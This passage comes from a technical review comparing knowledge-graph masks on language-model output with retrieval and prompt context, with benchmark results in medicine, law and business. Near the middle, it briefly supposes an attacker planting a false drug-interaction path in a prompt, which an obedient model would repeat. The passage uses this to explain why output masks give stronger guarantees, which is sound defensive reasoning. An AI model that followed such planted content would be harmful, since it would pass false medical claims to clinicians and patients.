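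Li and Song treat retrieval for relevance as a separate regime from soft grounding, their name for the reweighting, because retrieval adds to what the model reads without imposing a constraint. They also state that their paper doesn't introduce a new decoding algorithm. Their formula has a setting, $\lambda$, that anyone can raise by a known amount. A prompt has no such setting, so although repeating a triple ten times or adding a sterner instruction may strengthen the triple's influence, nobody can calculate in advance by how much.

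The experiment with shuffled triples supports the same conclusion. Two GPT models' scores fell even though the facts stayed the same. A penalty that depended only on how well an answer fits the facts would not produce that effect.

### From an allowed string to an assertion

Finally, Li and Song argue that what a system tells its users should match the strength of the constraint. A system that only retrieves can report that it used the graph as context, but not that the graph verifies every step. A system that reweights answers can report a score. A system with a hard limit can make stronger claims about support, but only if it declares what its graph covers.

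However, writing an allowed string isn't the same as asserting a claim. The path from miconazole to oral thrush is valid and true, but if software displays it in reply to a question about warfarin, a dentist may take it to mean that miconazole is safe to combine with warfarin, which no triple supports. In GCR, the paths aren't assertions to the user, because a second model uses them to write the answer. A system's assertions depend on its final text, its labels and the question, as well as on the mask.

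A mask justifies one narrow claim, that the graph contains this path. Software can print that claim beside the path, and a pharmacist can then look up each triple and its source. But a retrieval system can make the same claim by displaying triples directly from the database. Neither system can extend the claim to unchecked free text.

An assertion can be useful without a guarantee that a path is in the graph. Calibrated confidence scores, for example, show how likely an answer is to be correct. This information is entirely probabilistic, but a dentist may find it more useful than knowing that a path is in the graph. However, the scores may no longer match how often answers are correct if the kinds of questions change.

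There is a difference in kind, but it is narrower than the four steps suggest. It lies in whether a system excludes an output because the graph doesn't contain it. This doesn't always separate graph-constrained generation from retrieval, since a retrieval system can add a hard check and GCR removes its mask before the final answer. The two designs differ only in degree on truth, relevance and completeness.

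### Limits on inputs and limits on outputs

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, instead distinguish systems by whether they apply an ontology to what the model receives (the input side), the steps it takes (the process side) or what it writes (the output side). They claim that current business systems constrain inputs but not outputs. A model can therefore receive perfect context and still produce text that breaks the ontology's rules.

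Their main example is FAOS, a platform that Tuan developed. On the input side, software adds definitions of roles, terms and workflows to the prompt, by default up to 2,000 tokens. It also filters which tools are available to the model. In healthcare and finance, for instance, a tool must meet a higher quality threshold. On the process side, a person has to approve sensitive operations. On the output side, nothing checks the text against the ontology.

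Tuan and Sanyal propose a validator to fill this gap, but they hadn't built it. It would check that the ontology defines every specialist term in an answer and lists every regulation named, that every figure lies within the defined range, and that every handover between roles follows a defined pattern. They acknowledge that software would first have to translate free text into a formal language, and that this step is prone to error. Even with a perfect translation, the validator would accept a false figure that fell within the range.

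The claim about business systems in general goes further than the evidence, which comes from one platform. Counterexamples include Bosch's car-matching software, which discards any choice that isn't on its shortlist, and Microsoft's product assistant, which corrected answers after generation. The major model providers also sell constrained output as a service. It is safer to say that many business systems don't check the meaning of their output.

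The word "constrain" also covers two different things here. Definitions in a prompt influence the model but don't rule out any output. A tool filter can be a hard limit on action if the software refuses to run a tool that the filter has removed, even if the model calls it. Tuan and Sanyal put both on the input side, so where a limit applies is a separate question from how hard it is.

*To Know is to Construct* (2026) describes a system that uses a hard limit on output to choose what goes into the prompt. A model searches its stored memories by writing keys, under a mask that allows only keys that exist. Software then follows links from those keys, collects related memories and adds them to the prompt. The mask is as strict as GCR's, but the final answer is no more limited than in ordinary retrieval.

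Tuan and Sanyal also argue that ontologies offer something "categorically different" from retrieved documents, partly because software can check statements against formal definitions. That is true once someone has built the checker. Until then, an ontology in a prompt is text like any other, and the model's output might not conform to it.

### Hard cases

Liu and colleagues note that a graph can score, filter, mask or gate the alternatives a model chooses from, and that each of these restricts the model in a different way. Several systems are hard to classify.

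GRAD, a system by Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *GRAD*, acts directly on token scores but never forbids a token. Its graph isn't a knowledge graph. It records which tokens follow which in a small collection of text, with a weight for each pair. At every step, the software adds the graph's scores, rescaled, to the model's:

$$s^{\text{final}} = s^{\text{model}} + \alpha\, s^{\text{graph}}$$

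Here $\alpha$ sets the graph's influence, and a pair that the graph doesn't contain adds zero. Suppose a similar system used the example graph, and that after "miconazole →" the model scored "interacts" at 4 and "treats" at 2. If the graph added 3 to "treats" and nothing to "interacts", "treats" would win 5 to 4. If the model had scored "interacts" at 6 instead, "interacts" would win 6 to 5. A mask would exclude "interacts" in both cases.

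GRAD always picks the top-scoring token, so no other token can appear at that step. As with top-p sampling, which tokens are excluded depends on the model's scores as well as the graph's. On one set of factual questions, GRAD lowered the share of a small Llama model's attempted answers that were wrong or unverifiable from 79.1% to 70.5%, so the graph's influence improved the answers but fell far short of guaranteeing that they were correct.

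In *CA-RAG*, Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan (2026) use "constraint" in an even weaker sense. Their system drafts data-sharing agreements one section at a time. For each section, software looks up the requirements in an ontology and a policy graph, adds them to the search query, and puts them in the prompt with the retrieved passages. One triple in the policy graph states that the recipient agency PROHIBITS onward sharing without a legal basis, but the model could still write a clause that permits it.

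With six passages per section, adding the requirements to the search raised the share of relevant passages it found from 54% to 60%. The finished agreements covered 77.8% of the required clauses, compared with 75.9% for ordinary retrieval and 78.7% when the same requirements were only in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues' system scored higher than the prompt-only version on overall compliance. Every version left out more than a fifth of the required clauses.

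*NaviGATE* (2026) combines both approaches in one step. It predicts missing entities in graphs that also contain images and text. A mask limits the model's output to names of entities in the graph, which guarantees that the predicted entity exists. Retrieved candidates influence which entity the model picks by raising or lowering the scores of the allowed tokens.

Agents that explore a graph step by step, such as Think-on-Graph, choose from a list of links. If the software rejects any choice that isn't on the list, each step has a hard limit. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with Graph Explorer, another such agent, in which correct answers fell sharply when the relations an expert would have used were hidden from the list, although the graph stayed the same. But the limit covers only the exploration, and Think-on-Graph can still answer from parametric knowledge when its search runs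 out.

A reader that can only quote has a limit on the output itself. RetroLLM, which *To Know is to Construct* cites as related work, comes close to this because it generates its evidence under a mask built from an index of a document collection. A system that showed users only such quotations could not invent a sentence, though it could still quote one out of context.

| Case | What the graph or text acts on | Can it make an output impossible? | Classification |
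|---|---|---|---|
| Blended scores (GRAD) | Token scores | Not by itself | Influence on the output |
| Constraints on retrieval (CA-RAG) | Search query and prompt | No | Influence through the input |
| Mask plus retrieved evidence (NaviGATE) | Allowed names and their scores | Yes, names not in the graph | Hard limit on names, influence on the choice |
| Agent choosing from listed links | Each step of the search | Yes for steps, no for the answer | Hard limit on the process |
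| Reader that can only quote | Final text | Yes, anything not in the source | Hard limit on the output |
| Model that always obeys its context | Prompt | No | Influence through the input |

The hardest case is a model that keeps to the triples in its prompt, because its behaviour could look exactly like that of a masked model. Suppose it wrote a million paths and never departed from those triples. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that adding a constraint has no effect on a model that already follows it, so a mask would change none of those million paths.

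The difference is in what we can conclude about the next answer. If the obedient model succeeds a million times without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about three in a million, as long as future questions resemble past ones. The proof for the mask doesn't depend on that assumption. If an attacker hid an invented path from nystatin to warfarin in the prompt, the obedient model would follow it, but a masked model could not write it unless the attacker had also changed the graph.

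## Where the choice matters in medicine, law and regulated business

A hard limit on output is most useful when someone can list every valid answer in advance and a false answer does more harm than a missing one. Tasks within a profession differ on both points. For example, doctors choose diagnosis codes from an official list, but no list could contain all the advice they give.

| Task | Can someone list the valid answers? | Is the list complete? | Which error usually costs more? |
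|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a diagnosis code | Yes | Yes, for one release | A false code |
| Checking which drugs a hospital stocks | Yes | Yes, if the hospital updates it | Either |
| Finding drug interactions | Only the known ones | No | An omission |
| Giving clinical advice | No | – | Either |
| Citing a court case | Yes | Nearly, with a good database | A false citation |
| Arguing a legal point | No | – | Either |
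| Matching a record to a catalogue | Yes | Only if the catalogue is | A false match |

The last column is a rough judgement, since the consequences vary from case to case. For drug interactions, it is based on cases like the missing warning about miconazole and warfarin.

### Diagnosis codes and drug lists

Hospitals in the United States record diagnoses with codes from a list called ICD-10-CM. The 2026 release has 74,719 codes, according to Xu and Bouyarmane. The official list defines what counts as a code, so a mask that allows only listed codes never blocks a right answer, as long as someone updates it with each release.

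The mask can't tell whether a code fits the patient. R69, "illness, unspecified", is a valid code that conveys almost nothing.

Xu and Bouyarmane tested accuracy on shorter lists from other fields. On Banking77, where a model sorts bank customers' questions by topic, the mask raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 48.8% to 56.8%. On CLINC150, which covers requests to a digital assistant, the mask lowered the model's accuracy from 72.4% to 63.0%. In both tests, every masked answer was on the list, even when it was wrong.

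Customs officials use a similar system of codes to help determine the duty on imported goods. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026) uses a trie to limit a small model's output to valid customs codes. The first two digits of a code give its broad chapter, so a constrained model that gets them wrong can only produce a valid code from the wrong chapter. The paper also describes earlier work that trained a small Llama model on death certificates and limited its output to valid ICD-10 codes.

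A formulary, the list of drugs a hospital stocks or an insurer pays for, is also complete by definition, so software can query it and a language model only has to work out which drug the question is about. Whether that drug suits a particular patient can depend on allergies, other medicines and how severe the infection is, and the best response may be to ask for more information. A mask over drug names would stop the model inventing a drug, but it wouldn't help the model judge whether a drug suits the patient.

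### What clinical tests have measured

Luo and colleagues tested GCR on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy rose from 64% to 66% with ChatGPT and from 75% to 79% with GPT-4o-mini. They describe these gains as less significant than those on CSQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and suggest that reasoning over medical graphs requires specialist knowledge. ChatGPT did gain more on CSQA, at 6 points, but GPT-4o-mini gained only 3 points there, compared with 4 on MedQA.

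Both models are old, and they were compared with the same models using no graph, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. A multiple-choice question also lists the possible answers, so a model is unlikely to invent names, an error that a mask is good at preventing.

More recent models already know most of what MedQA tests. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, gave four OpenAI models facts from PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases and genes. A separate model wrote the database queries, so the test measured how much the answering models gained from the retrieved facts. The researchers then repeated the test with a graph about fictional drugs and diseases, which no model could have seen in training. The table shows accuracy.

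| Model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, with graph | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

The changes on MedQA are well within the margin of error. A simpler method that retrieved triples near the question did no better. The models did no better than chance on the invented facts until they had the graph.

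In another test, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones in the same graph. The models answered all the textbook questions correctly without the graph. On the invented facts, the graph raised their accuracy from between 22% and 33% to 100%. A fixed database lookup with no language model also answered every question correctly. When questions always take the same form, such as which drug treats a given disease, a system may need neither a longer prompt nor a mask.

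Models can sometimes guess new facts correctly. The researchers asked them which of several new drugs treated a given condition, using a set of 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026. Without the graph, the models were right about 84% of the time, mainly because drug names contain clues. A name ending in "-penem", for instance, suggests an antibiotic. The name pivekimab sunirine gives no such clue that the drug treats a rare blood cancer, and the models were right about it in only one of 12 attempts.

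Mandarapu and Kunkunuru both list addresses at Samyama, the company behind the graph database they tested, which is a reason to be more cautious about their positive results than about their MedQA result, where the product didn't help. The test on invented facts was also an easy case, because the graph contained every answer. They leave a test on a real hospital's private data to future work.

*Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a system that retrieves facts from a graph of 10 patients' records, taken from a research database. Its answers to factual queries included all the relevant information. Experts rated its answers to more complex questions an average of 4.25 out of 5, with no safety violations. But 10 patients are too few to show how often rare errors would occur. A model can't be expected to know a patient's record from training, so it needs some form of retrieval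 for this task.

Many doctors already use commercial tools that draw on medical literature. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the version later published in *Nature Medicine*, Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

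The study is contested. In its *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer of the first version wrote that the design and claims contained "fundamental flaws". Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also questioned one of the study's headline figures, a score of 88 for GPT on HealthBench, a test graded against criteria that doctors wrote. They concluded that the score must come from an easier version of the test, because even the ideal answers supplied with the full version scored only about 47 on it. The study also does not isolate the effect of retrieval, since the products may differ in many other ways. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on whether either kind of tool improves patient outcomes.

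Some reported gains from graphs are far larger. Tuan and Sanyal cite a 2026 article by Ali, Taha and Morsey in the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics*. According to their summary, accuracy on clinical questions was 98% with an ontology-based graph, compared with 37% for ChatGPT-4, and hallucination fell from 63% to 1.7%. Since 37% and 63% add up to 100%, the study may have counted every wrong answer from ChatGPT-4 as a hallucination.

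The questions may also have been narrow. *A Semantic Ontology for Modeling COVID-19 Data in Egyptian Hospitals* (Taha, Morsey and Ali, 2025), apparently by the same three researchers, presented an ontology for one disease in one country's hospitals. If the clinical questions were about such data, ChatGPT-4 could not have known many of the answers, and the comparison would resemble the one with fictional drugs. The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence about reliability across medicine.

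There is even less evidence on constrained output. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found 12 studies that used knowledge graphs. It grouped their approaches into retrieval, guided reasoning and verification of the generated text, with no separate category for limiting which tokens a model can generate.

### Citations to court cases

Lawyers have cited nonexistent cases because of language models, with what *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) calls "professional and judicial consequences". In 2024, researchers at Stanford found that leading commercial legal research tools still gave some false answers, even though they retrieved real documents. The models behind such tools have since changed, so that result is mainly of historical interest.

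A mask could limit citations to those in a database of real cases. This would prevent some errors but not others.

| Error | Would the mask prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Yes |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | Only if the list stores them as one entry |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | No |
| A later court has overruled the case | Only if someone has removed it from the list |

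Removing overruled cases has a cost too, because lawyers sometimes need to cite them, for instance to explain how the law changed.

The mask could also make some errors harder to find. Without it, a model defending a mistaken legal point might cite an invented case, which a colleague could discover in a minute by looking up the citation. With the mask on, the model has to cite a real case, and the colleague has to read the judgment to discover that it doesn't support the point. Adding "no authority found" to the list of permitted outputs would give the model an alternative, although it might not use it.

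Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well software handles such errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) contains 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain errors. The researchers chose that proportion to balance the test, so it is not an estimate of how often legal documents contain false citations. When they put a false case name or a non-existent citation in a brief, they changed every mention of it so that a checker could not find the error by comparing mentions.

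The researchers found misrepresented content the hardest error to create artificially, so they used statements that language models had made about what real cases decided. The original labels depended on whether two model outputs agreed, which doesn't establish whether either is right, so the researchers checked the data by hand.

*LegalCiteBench* (2026) examines how models respond when users ask them directly for authorities, or when retrieval is missing, incomplete or ineffective. In some tasks, the model has to recover the authorities that a judge cited in an opinion. This makes scoring easy to check, but it can penalise a model for naming another case that supports the point equally well. A mask built only from the judge's citations would block the model from naming that case.

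*When Citations Mislead?* uses recent appellate cases to test how well individual false claims can be detected, and describes this kind of detection in retrieval systems as particularly underexplored. These benchmarks test models and checking methods, not commercial products, so they don't update the Stanford findings on those products.

### An experiment with 1,800 runs

Tuan and Sanyal tested whether adding business knowledge to a prompt improves a model's answers. They wrote 50 tasks about terminology, performance measures, regulations and job roles in five industries. Three models did every task three times under each of four conditions, for 1,800 runs in total. One condition gave the model no extra context, and another added eight paragraphs of text about the industry to the prompt. The other two replaced the text with structured definitions from an ontology, and one of these also used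 a judge to flag weak answers. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Industry | No context | Text | Ontology | Ontology and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
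| Average | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Text had the highest average, but Tuan and Sanyal found no statistically significant difference between text and ontology on any of their four measures for this model. One reason may be that scores vary even when answers are generated the same way. The judge flagged weak answers without changing them, so the last two columns share a generation method, yet they differ by 0.08 in financial technology. That is more than the average gap of 0.06 between text and ontology.

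The text was also unusually good, because Tuan and Sanyal drew the paragraphs from the same material as the ontology and put them directly into the prompt. A typical retrieval system has to find the right passages in a large, untidy collection, and sometimes fails.

The scoring also has problems. The reference answers came from the ontology, so a correct answer that used a different definition could lose marks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored all the answers, including its own, and no human experts had checked its scores. Tuan and Sanyal cite research in which experts and language models agreed on only 64% to 68% of specialist tasks.

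The ontology's benefit depended on what the model already knew. It raised scores by 0.29 in Vietnamese banking and 0.28 in Vietnamese insurance, compared with an average of 0.12 in the three English-language industries. On a task about how long insurers take to assess applications, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.69. But on a task about the combined ratio, a standard measure of an insurer's claims and expenses relative to its premiums, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.50 with the ontology. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that the ontology's definitions displaced what the model knew.

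None of the four conditions limited what the model could write, so the experiment gives evidence about adding context, but not about whether an output limit would have reduced errors or caused omissions.

### Where hard rules help a business

Monka and colleagues provide more direct evidence with their system for matching car records to a catalogue. On their synthetic test, adding hard rules raised F1 from 0.08 to 0.66. This gain looks larger than it was because the previous step, converting the data to common formats, had lowered F1 from 0.32 to 0.08. Together, the two steps raised F1 by 0.34. The test was also deliberately difficult, so the gain on ordinary data might be smaller.

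Hard rules hurt results when they relied on the wrong feature. In a test of matching columns between databases, requiring matched columns to have the same data type lowered a ranking score from 1.00 to 0.94 because some correct matches had different types.

A rule can also fail without warning. At one carmaker, an internal code in the records could be the same as one the catalogue used for a different vehicle. The rule then left a shortlist containing only wrong cars, and because the shortlist wasn't empty, the software didn't relax the rule. Monka and colleagues changed the software so that it also relaxes a rule when even the best remaining entry is a poor match. They recommend hard rules only for features that determine the match.

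### What false statements and omissions cost

A business choosing between the designs needs to know how often each kind of error occurs and what it costs. Suppose a company tests both designs on 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

| Design | False statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 40 | 20 |
| Limited output | 5 | 190 |

If a false statement costs $F$ and an omission costs $O$, the limited system is cheaper when

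$$5F + 190O < 40F + 20O$$

This simplifies to $35F > 170O$, or

$$\frac{F}{O} > \frac{170}{35} \approx 4.9$$

Limiting output to the knowledge graph is worth doing only if a false statement does more than about 4.9 times as much harm as an omission. That could easily be true of citations in a court filing, where an invented case may bring a penalty and a missing one may mean another hour of research. It is unlikely to be true of drug interactions, because an omission can be fatal.

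The threshold falls if the limited system flags some of its omissions. Suppose it flags 150 of its 190 omissions and passes them to a person, each at a tenth of the cost of an unnoticed one. The 190 omissions then cost as much as 55 unnoticed ones, and the threshold is $(55-20)/35 = 1$. If a more complete list instead reduced the omissions to 25, all unnoticed, the threshold would be about 0.14. Either change can therefore determine which design is cheaper.

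Average costs can hide rare but severe errors. A missed drug interaction counts as one omission whether it causes mild nausea or a brain haemorrhage. A company could assign costs by severity, or set a maximum rate for the worst errors and compare costs only between designs that stay within it.

### Limited fields inside free prose

Many professional documents combine free text with entries that must be constrained. A hospital letter, for example, might explain a patient's condition in ordinary prose but also contain a diagnosis code. As in DoG, software can switch the mask on only where it is needed, here for the code. Xu and Bouyarmane built a version of this for structured output, in which each field with a fixed list gets its own trie and a general grammar handles the rest. With a list of 5,000 entries, their software took 37 milliseconds to prepare the constraints, compared with 150 for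 a standard tool. They didn't measure the whole system's speed on structured output.

Their results also support letting the model reason freely before it makes a limited choice. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

| Test | Method | No mask | Mask on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | Answer at once | 48.8% | 56.8% |
| Banking77 | Reason first | 37.6% | 61.0% |
| CLINC150 | Answer at once | 72.4% | 63.0% |
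| CLINC150 | Reason first | 61.0% | 73.8% |

Having the model reason before answering lowered accuracy on both tests when there was no mask. Xu and Bouyarmane attribute such drops to output that was harder to turn into a valid label. The best result on each test came from letting the model reason first and masking only the final answer.

A developer who uses a commercial model may not be able to supply all 74,719 diagnosis codes as a list. The developer can instead search for the 50 most likely codes and limit the model to those, with a "none of these" option in case the search misses the right one.

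A model can fill each field with a valid value and still produce a wrong combination. If one field lists drugs and another lists doses, the model could pair a drug with a dose meant for a different one. Software can prevent this by allowing only the doses recorded for a drug once the model has chosen it. The dose may still be wrong for a child or someone with kidney disease if the records don't cover those cases.

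Text outside the constrained fields can contradict them. A letter could give the correct dose in its field and then advise the patient to double it. Software can search the rest of the text for doses, codes and citations, but it can miss some. A stricter method is to have the model write a placeholder wherever a dose belongs, which software then replaces with the stored value and its source. Software could fill in citations in a legal draft the same way and show the relevant passage of the judgment beside each one, to help a lawyer check that the case supports the point.

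Some businesses could use a language model to extract facts from documents and a database to answer questions about them. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tried this with 40 invented facts that appeared only in written documents, asking two questions about each. A model extracted each fact once and stored it in a graph, labeled as extracted, and a lookup then answered repeat questions without a model. This took 40 model calls, compared with 80 when a model read the document for every question. Both methods answered all the questions correctly. However, an error in a stored fact would recur in every later answer that used it, so someone would need to review the facts first.
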